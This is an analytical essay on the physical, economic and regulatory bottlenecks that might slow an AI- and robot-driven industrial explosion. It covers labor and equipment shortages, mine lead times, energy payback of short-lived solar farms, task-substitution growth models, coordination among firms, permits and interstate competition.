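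Manufacturers report several problems at once. In a 2026 survey with 95 responses, *The global aerospace supply chain*, the consultancy Roland Berger asked suppliers whether they lacked workers, machines or money to increase production. Suppliers also mentioned other obstacles, including skill gaps, shortages of materials and unreliable commitments from the aircraft and engine makers that buy their parts. In *America's Tech Ambitions Outrunning Industrial Realities*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2025) likewise treat the technical workforce as one of three limits on American industry, along with energy and supply chains.

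The best sign of a shortage of installers would be finished equipment sitting at sites with no one to connect it. There is some evidence of equipment going unused. A technical director at the software company Cognite told Power Magazine that available supplies can become unusable inventory, but he blamed slow procedures at utilities, not a lack of crews. The turbines shipped without blades are evidence of the opposite problem, crews waiting for equipment.

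### Whether every equipment shortage is a labor shortage

Some people argue that every equipment shortage is really a shortage of workers further up the supply chain. They say there would be enough transformers now if suppliers at every stage had had enough workers.

This is a reasonable account of how equipment comes to exist, but it is much less useful for predicting what extra workers could do today. To shorten the current queue, they need machines and materials that are already available.

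The argument is therefore strongest for jobs such as winding coils, making molds and inspecting castings, where a plant may have room for more people but can't find or train them. Robots could probably raise output at such a plant within months. The reports of labor shortages suggest many plants are in this position, though few give figures for idle equipment.

It fails in the short run where a unique machine limits output. If a forging press already runs day and night and makes 50 rotors a year, a thousand more workers can't raise its output. Robots could help build another press, and in the long run they could build the factories that make presses, so even this limit depends partly on labor. But the new press would come too late for turbines due next year, as with the machine tools that American factories lacked in 1941.

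More labor would barely reduce the time it takes to qualify a new supplier. If a turbine maker wants to see a new supplier's blades survive a year of operation, the supplier has to wait a year. Buyers could shorten the wait by accepting more risk.

The argument fails most clearly when a company could expand but chooses not to. GE Vernova's decision not to plan for more capital depends on how much demand it expects and how profitable its current queue of orders is. More workers would give it a reason to expand only if they made expansion cheaper or less risky.

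The same caution may cause some labor shortages. If it takes two years to train a casting specialist and the boom may end in three, a foundry has little reason to take on many apprentices. It would later be short of specialists, although it could have trained more if it had trusted the demand to last.

### Whether robots would make suppliers less cautious

Robots that could copy a skill from one another would remove the cost of training people for a boom that might end. A supplier could also rent the robots or move them to other work when orders fell, which is easier than moving a forging press. The supplier would then risk less money on workers, but it could still lose what it spent on the press and the building.

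Faster construction could help even more, because a supplier wouldn't have to predict demand so far ahead. Suppose a plant costs $500 million and earns $125 million a year while a boom lasts, and the boom ends six years after the supplier decides to build. If construction takes three years, the plant earns $375 million before the boom ends, so the supplier loses $125 million. If robots cut construction to one year at the same cost, the plant earns $625 million and the supplier profits by $125 million.

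Very fast growth would also make overbuilding less risky. A supplier with 50 percent more capacity than the market needs would wait about 14 years for demand to catch up if the market grew by 3 percent a year, but only about seven months if it doubled every year. Once such growth was well established, most suppliers would probably worry more about building too little than too much.

At the start, suppliers have to invest before they know the growth will last. American turbine orders in 2025 were more than five times their long-term average, yet manufacturers still preferred to extend existing plants. Companies that make gears, forgings and transformers might respond just as cautiously to a surge in demand for robots, which would lengthen the first doubling much more than later ones.

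Even without robots, buyers can reduce this caution by taking on the risk themselves. SoftBank, a Japanese investor in AI, has paid more than half the price of almost 8 gigawatts of equipment for a single site in Ohio, years before GE Vernova will deliver most of it. The American government went further in the Second World War and paid for many of the new plants itself. An investor who was sure robots were about to multiply industrial output could do the same for a forge or a steel mill, but the new plant would still take time to build and qualify.

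## Energy and raw materials

Making gears, forgings and transformers takes ore and energy. Skeptics make three claims about these inputs. The first is that the world would run out of them, which would stop growth after some number of doublings. The second is that they would become more expensive to extract, which would slow every doubling. The third is that new mines and power plants open too slowly, which would mainly delay the first doubling.

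### Whether materials would run out

Exponential growth uses up even a large stock quickly. According to the appendices of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, mines produce about 23 million metric tons of copper a year and have reserves of 980 million, enough for 43 years at the present rate. If output doubled every year, the reserves would last about five years. Reserves include only deposits that companies have found and could mine at a profit today. Estimates that include poorer and undiscovered deposits are 5 or 6 billion tons, but yearly doubling would use up even that in less than eight years.

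A copper shortage would not necessarily stop growth, because aluminum can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminum cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminum are about 1.3 times larger. Aluminum makes up roughly 8 percent of the Earth's crust, and iron is also plentiful. Some rarer metals are harder to replace. The strong magnets in compact motors often contain dysprosium, and ordinary ferrite magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Because robots have a motor at every joint, a dysprosium shortage could affect their production early.

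Oil is the clearest example of a material that would run out. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into building the factories, roads and machines that exist now. An economy four times as large would need three more sets of this capital, which at 500 billion barrels each would use all the recoverable oil and leave none for driving or heating.

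Oil would probably become scarce well before then. Binder estimates that doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including everyday uses. If that took five years, the world would need 140 to 200 billion barrels a year, around four to five times what it produces now. Yet he expects costs to rise steeply once output is about 10 percent above today's. His estimate of the oil needed may be too high, since builders could use electric trucks and a fast-growing economy would not need more of every kind of capital. Even so, oil output would have to grow enormously within a few years.

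Natural gas would last longer than oil, because people have used only 16 percent of the recoverable supply. It would run short when the economy was roughly eight to ten times its present size. Coal is far more plentiful, but burning it at that scale would be disastrous for the climate. The shortage of oil is therefore mainly a reason to expect a switch to another energy source, which might not allow such fast growth.

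### How much poorer deposits would slow growth

*Acid test*, a Mining.com report on the International Energy Agency's 2026 minerals outlook, says the average copper content of mined ore has fallen 40 percent since 1991. Expanding an existing mine now takes 65 percent more capital per unit of output than in 2020, about as much as building a new one. The agency expects mines to supply about 25 percent less copper than the world will need in 2035. That forecast is based on ordinary growth in demand, so a robot boom would start from a shortage.

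Binder tests the effect of poorer deposits by raising the amount of capital that mines and wells need per unit of output. The maximum growth rate is 0.79 a year at today's costs, and the table shows the rates at higher costs. All these rates are for plants that run day and night, with robots and computers that cost as much as he expects.

| What becomes more expensive | Twice the capital | Five times | Ten times |
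|---|---|---|---|
| All mining and drilling | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Only oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Only iron, gold, silver and similar ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Only copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

If all mines and oil and gas fields became ten times as expensive, the doubling time would lengthen from 0.9 to 2.2 years, mostly because of oil and gas. Metal mines hold much less capital than oil and gas fields, so making the mines more expensive adds little to the total. Also, most of the metal in a fast-growing economy would be steel, and the best iron ore is only about twice as rich as the worst that companies mine.

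Copper gets more expensive faster. When the share of copper in the ore halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each ton of metal, although smelting costs stay about the same. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per ton if the economy doubled, 2 times as much if it grew fivefold, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. After tenfold growth, the ore would be about 0.15 percent copper. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

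The recent 65 percent increase suggests that his figure for the first doubling may be too low, since the world mined far less than a doubling's worth of copper in those years. General inflation in construction costs may explain part of the increase. But this figure hardly affects the growth rate, which would fall by only about 0.02 a year even if copper and similar mines needed ten times as much capital. Poorer metal deposits are therefore a weak objection to fast growth over the first few doublings, provided mines can open in time.

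### Why new mines take so long

*From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) reports an average of 16 years from discovering a deposit to producing metal, based on 232 projects. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 65,000-fold in that time. The 203 mines that have opened took an average of 14 years, while the 29 still in development will average almost 30 if they open when expected. The second average is high partly because the faster projects have already opened.

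Mine lead times seem to be getting longer. Manalo (2024) found an average of 12.7 years for mines that opened between 2005 and 2009 and 17.9 years for those that opened between 2020 and 2023. Comparisons with the 1990s exaggerate the trend because the 2026 study covers only mines discovered since 1990, so none that opened in the 1990s could have taken more than ten years to open.

Only a small part of the wait is construction. Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024), in *Mine development times*, divide the 15.7-year average for an earlier group of 127 mines into three stages:

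- **Discovery, exploration and studies:** 11.9 years.
- **Deciding to build:** 1.5 years.
- **Construction until startup:** 2.3 years, or 2.4 for copper mines and 3.9 for nickel mines.

The American mining industry's main lobby group, which wants faster permits, supported this study. The stages don't show how much time permits take, because companies apply for them during the studies and again before construction. Manalo (2023) estimated that permits take seven to ten years in the United States and about two in Canada and Australia. Manalo (2026) gives permit problems as the main reason that mines due to open from 2026 onward are late. The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona was discovered in 1995 but may not produce anything until the mid-2030s. Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and the project still needs state permits for water, air and waste.

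Money can cause equally long delays. Russia's Bystrinskoye copper mine took 32 years to open, partly because its owners had trouble raising funds. In British Columbia, university researchers studied 27 mines that had received environmental approval since 1995, and only seven had opened on time. Economic causes such as metal prices were the most common reason for the 20 delays, and regulation was a factor in only three, according to *Economics, not regulation, the main reason behind delay in British Columbia's mines*. Two mining groups called the study flawed and said permits were the major obstacle, according to *BC mining groups reject permitting delays, economic benefits study*. They have a point, because the study covered only mines that already had environmental approval and so left out the years spent getting it.

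High prices during an industrial explosion would remove many of the financial delays and pay for more exploration. S&P Global's *World Exploration Trends 2026* (2026) puts worldwide exploration spending on metals other than iron at $12.4 billion in 2025, less than 2 percent of what the four largest data-center builders planned to spend in 2026. The share spent on searching new areas was the smallest on record. Robots could shorten exploration, the longest stage, by drilling many test holes at once and working through the night.

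The first doublings would not need new discoveries. Geologists have already identified about 2.1 billion tons of copper, more than twice as much as people have ever mined. If governments approved these deposits at once, a typical copper mine could open in about two and a half years, well within the four to five years that Binder's transition model gives for the first doubling. Robots could shorten construction further, though less at a deposit like Resolution, where the ore is a kilometer underground and only a few machines can work at the bottom of a shaft.

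More labor would do little to relieve some other shortages. More than 15 percent of the world's newly mined copper is dissolved out of ore with sulfuric acid. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off sulfur from the Gulf, and China then banned exports of the acid. Some copper producers had only 30 to 60 days of supplies left, according to the Mining.com report. Accidents can also remove capacity for years. A mudflow hit the Grasberg mine in Indonesia in September 2025, and the IEA doesn't expect a full recovery until 2028.

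### Growth on electricity alone

Power plants can also take years to open, especially nuclear plants and those that need scarce gas turbines. Solar farms don't need these turbines, but they need more capital for the same output. To see how much these constraints matter, Binder calculated the maximum growth rate for one power source at a time, assuming that electricity replaced all fossil fuels. He also assumed that electricity could do the same work with a third as much energy, because electric motors waste less than engines do.

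| Power supply | Growth per year at 2023 costs | At projected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The fossil-fuel economy grows at 0.79 a year at today's costs and at 0.58 if oil and gas need five times as much capital. The results for solar and wind without storage are too favorable, because factories that run day and night need power even when the sun and wind don't provide it.

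These results weaken Binder's main estimate that the economy could double in 1.2 years. That estimate doubles the cost of mining and fossil fuels, which lowers growth only to 0.70 a year before construction delays. For solar with batteries at projected 2030 costs, he puts growth at 0.45 a year. Similar construction delays would lower that to about 0.40, and the economy would take 1.7 years to double.

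### Energy payback time as a limit on growth

A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has an energy payback time of ten days. If all its energy went into making more panels, their number could grow by at most 10% a day. In general, a system with a payback time of T can't grow faster than 1/T, so its doubling time is at least 0.69T. This holds even if labor, land and everything else are free.

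Later in his series, Binder applied this limit to the whole American economy. He assumed that plants run day and night and need no equipment for human workers, which gives a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year with today's fuels. He then assumed that everything runs on electricity from large solar farms like today's. The electricity industry would need 1.6 years to generate the electricity that it and its suppliers use to replace it. That limits growth to 0.64 a year, and including the cost of all other capital lowers it to 0.48, a doubling time of 1.4 years. The calculation doesn't appear to include batteries, which would slow growth further.

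Solar farms take a long time to generate as much energy as was used to build them, because almost all of that energy is used before the panels produce anything. More efficient steel and aluminum plants would help only a little. The best plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy the chemistry requires, and decades of engineering have barely lowered that figure. Recovering the energy much sooner would therefore require solar farms that contain much less material.

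### A solar farm that lasts one year

Much of the material in a solar panel helps it survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designed a system to last only one year. Its panels are sheets of plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square meter, that robots would roll out on the ground and staple down. Two thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very well, generate the electricity.

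In a sunny place, a square meter of this film would produce an average of 40 watts. Making it takes 4.1 megajoules, which it would produce in just over a day. With cables, converters, a 1,000-kilometer power line and iron-based batteries included, the whole system would take about ten days to produce the energy used to build it.

Factories also take energy to build. Building an aluminum smelting cell takes as much energy as making the aluminum it produces in 16 days. This hardly matters if the cell lasts for years and the economy grows slowly. But if everything doubled every 13 days, the average cell would be 19 days old, and building the cells would nearly double the energy needed per ton of aluminum.

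With the factories included, the system could double in 13 days, or 16 if new equipment takes time to start working. Binder's four versions, with and without batteries and long power lines, double in about ten days to a month, even with delays of up to 12 days at each step between factories. He treats these doubling times as a limit set by energy alone. An economy that could expand its energy supply this fast might still have to wait for chips, vehicles and robots, whose supply chains are much longer.

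### How well the design holds up

Nobody has built such a system. The AI model Claude helped design it and estimated the size and construction time of its factories. Most would take two to three weeks to build, while Binder says large factories take about six months with today's best practice. If every factory took six months, a rough version of his calculation gives a doubling time of about a month. If the factories also needed as much capital as today's, it would be about two months. The conclusion that energy could double much faster than once a year therefore doesn't depend on building factories in weeks.

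It does depend much more on the panels. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have converted 28 percent of sunlight into electricity, and Binder assumes 25 percent for finished panels. But manufacturers don't yet make these cells on a large scale, and moisture damages them. If perovskite panels proved impractical, builders could still save energy by making silicon panels lighter and less durable, but probably not nearly as much. A catalyst in the batteries has also lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year.

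If the system doubled every 16 days, panels that lasted only one year would barely slow its growth. Even if the rest of the economy grew more slowly, replacing every panel, cable and battery once a year would take only about 3 percent of the energy they produced, not counting the factories.

To supply 18 terawatts, roughly as much power as the world uses now, the film would have to cover at least 450,000 square kilometers, about the area of Sweden. Robots would have to replace more than 1,200 square kilometers of it every day and recover about a million tons of lead each year. Abundant robot labor would help most with this part of the design, because the work is simple, repetitive and on open ground.

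Putting the factories side by side would avoid long journeys between them, but the ore and the best sunlight are often in different places. The design also needs so much iodine and cesium that it would use up the known reserves of both at about 100 terawatts, only two or three doublings above today's power use. Binder thinks seawater could supply more iodine and that other designs could do without cesium. Robots could build the seawater plants, but they couldn't shorten a year-long outdoor test of a new panel design.

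The amount of land on Earth limits solar power, however much labor is available. Solar panels covering all of it would produce about 6,000 terawatts, which is between eight and nine doublings from today's energy use. If energy use doubled every month, it would reach that limit within nine months.

Heat would become a problem earlier. At 1,000 terawatts, about six doublings from now, nuclear power would add at least 2 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface, roughly half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power would add heat too, because dark panels absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. If desert sand reflects 35 percent of sunlight and a panel reflects 10 percent, each square meter of panel absorbs about 50 extra watts to produce 40 watts of electricity. A very large solar economy in the desert could therefore warm the planet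 about as much as a nuclear one.

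## Tasks left to people, coordination and permission

The Earth has enough energy and raw materials for industry to double several times. Growth could still stall much earlier if robots could do most jobs but people had to do the rest. Firms would also have to coordinate their plans, and governments would have to let them build.

### How the slowest task limits output

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call a task a weak link when a shortage of it holds back the whole product. They combine tasks with a standard formula, shown here in simplified form:

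Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, each x is the amount of one task, and the a's are weights that add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can substitute one task for another. If a task's relative price rises by 1 percent, producers use σ percent less of it relative to the others. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

Suppose a factory has two equally important tasks, making parts and fitting them together, and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and output is 1/(0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each task done. Both amounts start at 1, so output does too. If robots make a hundred times as many parts but the amount of fitting doesn't change, output rises to 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98. With σ at 0.3, the main assumption in Jones and Tonetti's paper, it rises only to 1.35.

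Economists disagree about how low σ is. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because a review of many studies found roughly that value for substitution between labor and capital, and they argue that single tasks must be even harder to substitute. They also point out that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, although computers became far more powerful. The formula predicts this fall when σ is below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for labor and capital and suspect that values below about a third are implausible.

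### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti used their model to estimate how American productivity would have grown if machines had improved as fast as they did, but firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. In this scenario, at least 87 percent of the growth in private business productivity between 1950 and 2023 disappears.

Automating a task adds almost nothing at first, because a firm switches when the machine costs about the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. But as a machine's work gets cheaper, it becomes a smaller part of total cost and further improvement matters less, so growth depends on automating new tasks.

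The 87 percent figure rests on weak data. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks and estimate what share of them machines did in each decade. Its estimates rise from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually went half as fast, the machines' advantage would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. The 87 percent figure also depends on σ. The loss is 57 percent with σ at 0.1 and 134 percent with σ at 0.5, and a loss above 100 percent would mean that productivity fell.

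Jones and Tonetti's projections show growth speeding up slowly. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Incomes then explode before 2060 if machines can eventually do everything. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is half a percent a year. They agree with Binder that full automation would bring very fast growth, but in their model the last tasks take decades to automate.

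### If people still do one task in twenty

Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for decades include caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. Industry could expand without the first three. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show that machines can multiply quickly even if making consumer goods still requires workers, as long as making machines does not. In one version of their model, consumption's growth rate is a fixed fraction of capital's. If that fraction is a third and capital doubles every year, consumption doubles every three years.

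Electrical work matters more, because every factory needs wiring. Binder argues that output could grow 20-fold if people still did one task in twenty. His argument assumes that workers freed by automation would move to the tasks that remain. He expects that engineers will probably have automated those tasks by the time industry needs more workers.

Jones and Tonetti get a much lower limit for the same case, mainly because they don't move the freed workers. Erdil and Besiroglu give formulas for both assumptions. The table applies them to an economy in which people still do 5 percent of the work and robots can do unlimited amounts of the rest.

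| Substitution between tasks | Highest output if freed workers don't move | Highest output if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times today's | 20 times |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| σ = 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Binder's 20-fold figure thus rests on a cautious assumption, that there is no substitution, and a very optimistic one, that every freed worker can do the remaining job. If only one freed worker in ten could do it, the number doing it would rise from 5 to 14.5 per 100 workers, and without substitution output could grow only 2.9-fold.

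The workers would also have to move into the remaining work quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American labor force at 165 million, so 5 percent is about 8 million people. If output doubled every year, another 8 million would have to start in the first year, 16 million in the second and 33 million in the third. During the Second World War, American industry and the armed forces took in roughly 15 million people over about three years.

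Training might be easier than we'd expect from these numbers. Jones and Tonetti note that tasks that are hard for machines are often easy for people, so the remaining work might largely require only ordinary dexterity and eyesight. AI could also talk a beginner through each step. But doing some repairs well takes years of experience, which instructions can't fully replace.

The remaining work might also be far from where the freed workers live. A former accountant in Chicago can't fit pipes at an Arizona mine without moving there, and Boeing's trouble in Seattle in 1943 shows how much pay, housing and child care affect whether people come and stay. If robots lacked judgment rather than touch, people could control them from home.

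It also matters a lot which industry the work is in. Construction's share of output roughly quadruples in Binder's fastest-growing economy. If the 5 percent of workers whom robots couldn't replace were all in construction, the country would run out of workers once total output had grown about fivefold.

### Coordination among firms

Even if robots could do every task, separate firms would still have to agree on what to build. For example, if a gear maker moves its mounting holes to suit one customer, another customer may be unable to finish any robots until someone redesigns the joint.

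Changing designs becomes more of a problem as growth speeds up. Suppose a supplier needs nine months to make the tooling for a robot hand. If the robot maker redesigns the hand every six months, the tooling is out of date before it is ready. The robot maker could stop changing the design, but then, as with plants built in parallel, it would repeat any fault in a huge number of robots.

Firms may also wait for one another to invest. Suppose five suppliers must all expand before a robot maker can double its output. Each gains $30 million if all five expand but loses $40 million if it expands and any of the others doesn't. A supplier should expand only if it thinks there is more than a 57 percent chance (40/70) that the other four will too. If those four decide independently, each must be at least 87 percent likely to expand for the chance to be that high. All five might therefore hold back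 from a profitable investment.

AI planning could help a great deal with mismatched parts and changing designs. It could check that parts fit before anyone makes them, predict which parts will run short, and work out how a design change would affect each supplier's tooling. It could also calculate the best plan for the five suppliers, but each would still need a reason to believe the others would follow it.

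That reason has to come from a contract, common ownership or government authority. The robot maker could promise to pay for the parts even if it never used them, or it could buy the suppliers. A government could guarantee the orders or allocate materials, as the United States did during the war.

A planner also needs firms to report honestly. American manufacturers exaggerated their needs in 1942 to get more material, and a firm with capable AI could do so more convincingly. Automatic stock counts would make exaggerating harder, but firms would have to share them with a planner who might also work for their competitors.

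### Permits, safety rules and local opposition

A company loses less by waiting for a permit than by waiting for a building to go up, because it hasn't yet committed its steel and machines. If permits took two years and industry doubled every year, companies could in principle apply now for the plants that an economy four times as large would need, though they would have to predict correctly what to build and where.

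A limit on the number of permits would be more serious. Suppose a country has 100 plants and its officials can approve 100 new ones a year. The first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four, however many robots are available. AI could prepare and check the applications, but it couldn't shorten a public comment period required by law.

Safety rules can also give automated work back to people. Erdil and Besiroglu use the example of laws that forbid AI in hospitals or courtrooms without human supervision. A rule that a licensed electrician must inspect every connection in a new factory would have the same effect on construction.

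Companies might also choose to keep people in charge if AI proved unreliable. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could plausibly prevent explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by at least 30 percent a year, if people kept a quarter of tasks and σ was about a third. By their formulas, output could then rise eightfold if the freed workers moved to the remaining tasks, but only twofold if they didn't.

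According to a summary of an interview with Binder, reposted by Grilo, the economy could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. This is reasonable as far as compliance costs go, since the American plants in Binder's data already had pollution controls and safety equipment. But his calculation doesn't include a limit on how many plants officials will approve.

Local opposition would probably increase as more gets built. People near a new smelter put up with noise and traffic and compete with it for water and power, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. Very profitable companies could compensate them more than companies do now. But some objections aren't about money, such as the tribes' objection to the Resolution copper mine.

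### Whether competition between states would override restraint

Binder thinks regulation would delay an industrial explosion but is very unlikely to stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in the next state. If the United States held back and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from going ahead.

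Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. They cite England's attempt to keep its new industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and England eventually repealed the bans. But England was trying to stop foreigners from using machines that its own factories used freely, so the case is much weaker evidence about whether a government can limit building on its own territory, where a large factory is hard to hide.

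They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. But it may have slowed their spread a great deal, since only nine countries have them eight decades after the first test.

A country that welcomed the robots might also depend on countries that didn't. Few firms make advanced lithography machines and turbine blades, so a small group of governments could hold back much of the world for years. A small country would also start far behind. If it had 1 percent of the world's industry, it would need between six and seven doublings to match the present world total, which would take about eight years at 1.2 years per doubling.

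Governments already accept slower growth for other reasons. American mining permits take far longer than Canadian or Australian ones, and the risk of losing mines to those countries hasn't closed the gap. The rewards of growth would be much greater in an industrial explosion, so governments may be less willing to accept delays. But rivalry can also add restrictions. A government afraid of a rival's robot factories might block sales of chips or machine tools to that rival, and both economies would then probably grow more slowly.

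### Who would buy the output

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. People would therefore want the goods, but they might not have the money to buy them. Trammell and Korinek find that labor's share of income falls toward zero in most models where machines can easily replace workers.

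Governments could tax the owners of the machines and give the money to everyone else. Otherwise, most demand would have to come from the owners and governments, and growth would depend on the choices of far fewer buyers.

Some buyers may also prefer goods made or services performed by people. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports, the arts and religious services as possible cases. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5 to 10 percent of present tasks would be valuable only if people did them, and calculate that output could still grow a thousandfold or more. The thousandfold figure assumes unlimited amounts of everything else, so it shows only that such preferences wouldn't stop the first few doublings. Erdil and Besiroglu add that energy use and military production could still grow very fast even if these preferences held back GDP.

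### How far growth models can be trusted

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. Together the objections are more serious. If five independent objections each had a 15 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 56 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the real objections are partly linked, which lowers the combined chance. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work.

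An economy growing 30 percent a year doubles in 2.6 years. An obstacle too weak to prevent growth at that rate could still keep industry from doubling every year.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, an economist debating Besiroglu doubts that anyone can extend growth models so far beyond past experience. Economists try to leave out only details that hardly affect the answer, but a detail that is safe to ignore at 2 percent growth may be decisive at 30 percent. Besiroglu answers that growth is already much faster than it was before the Industrial Revolution. He is right that growth rates can change greatly, but that acceleration took generations, so we can't infer from it that training, contracts and permits could keep up with an economy that doubled every year.
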